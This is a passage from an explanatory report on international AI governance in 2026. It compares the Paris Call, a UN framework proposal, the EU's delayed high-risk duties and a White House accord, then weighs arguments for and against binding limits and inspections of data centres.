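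The Paris Call followed on 9 November. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Two weeks later President Macron of France put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the launch, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories promise common evaluation methods, alerts about serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training.

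At the summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment in force since July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems include AI used for hiring or credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

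| Feature | White House accord | Paris Call | UN proposal | EU high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company's signature | A signature; covers "frontier models" without defining them | Undecided | The system's intended use |
| Approval before release | None | None | Undecided | Assessment before sale, often by the company itself |
| Leverage over outsiders | None | None in the text | Undecided | Access to the EU market |
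| Verification | Auditors hired by the companies | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Independent oversight | National authorities, with fines |
| Scope | Broad safety practices | Broad safety practices | Broad risk management | A long list of uses |
| Expiry or revision | No end date | No end or review date | A year to develop the framework | No end date; the Commission can amend the list of uses |

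Of the four, only the EU's duties are designed to bind companies that never agreed to them, and those duties have not yet begun. The White House accord is most like the voluntary pause of 1974 because it depends on a few developers keeping their word. Unlike that pause, in which scientists deferred specific experiments, the accord does not require any company to stop anything. The NIH could also withdraw a laboratory's funding, whereas an AI company chooses and pays its own auditor.

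The Paris Call commits developers to building a way to shut models down, but sets no level of risk at which they must use it. Macron told the Barbados summit that agreeing to the Call's principles should be a condition of market access, allAfrica reports. That condition would give the Call the leverage it lacks. But to enforce it, officials would first have to turn phrases such as "where appropriate" into rules clear enough to tell whether a company had complied.

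Guterres's one-year deadline is ambitious but has a precedent. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated the main treaty on civil aviation in about a month in 1944. Those governments all wanted aircraft to cross borders safely, while the leading AI powers are competing with each other. The Cartagena Protocol took three and a half years from the first negotiating session. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026. A year might be enough to agree on common tests, but probably not on binding limits with inspections.

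In 2026, EU governments postponed rules on AI, largely because the technical standards that companies need were not ready, and AI products stay on sale in the meantime. In 1999, they had done the opposite, holding back modified crops until new rules were ready. The 2026 amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with almost three years for the gene-editing law. The EU can evidently change technology law quickly when it wants to, although this change mostly gave companies more time.

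### The arguments over stronger limits

Competition is the main argument for binding international limits. A company that spends longer on safety may lose customers to one that does not, and Trager and colleagues warn that countries could weaken their rules for the same reason. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A common rule would let their companies slow down without falling behind one another. Supporters can also argue against waiting, because an agreement based on counting chips will become harder to verify as algorithms improve and more factories make advanced chips.

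The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Slower progress could delay medical treatments, and the patients who would have benefited might never know. Even supporters of halting superintelligence development concede that a halt would give up useful capabilities, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian governments. Cihon and colleagues add that a badly designed central institution could be worse than none, because it might be hard to reform and block better efforts. Others would start with domestic rules. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, wants strong legal liability and regulation for American developers.

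These objections are strongest against a world body that would license every model. They are weaker against an agreement between the United States and China on the largest training runs, because it would leave existing services alone and both countries could partly check compliance for themselves. But each would have to let the other's inspectors, or international ones, into some of its most valuable data centres. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept such openness only in proportion to the danger they see. In 2001 the United States judged that inspections for biological weapons would expose more secrets than violations, and it would have to reach the opposite conclusion about AI to accept inspections of its data centres.
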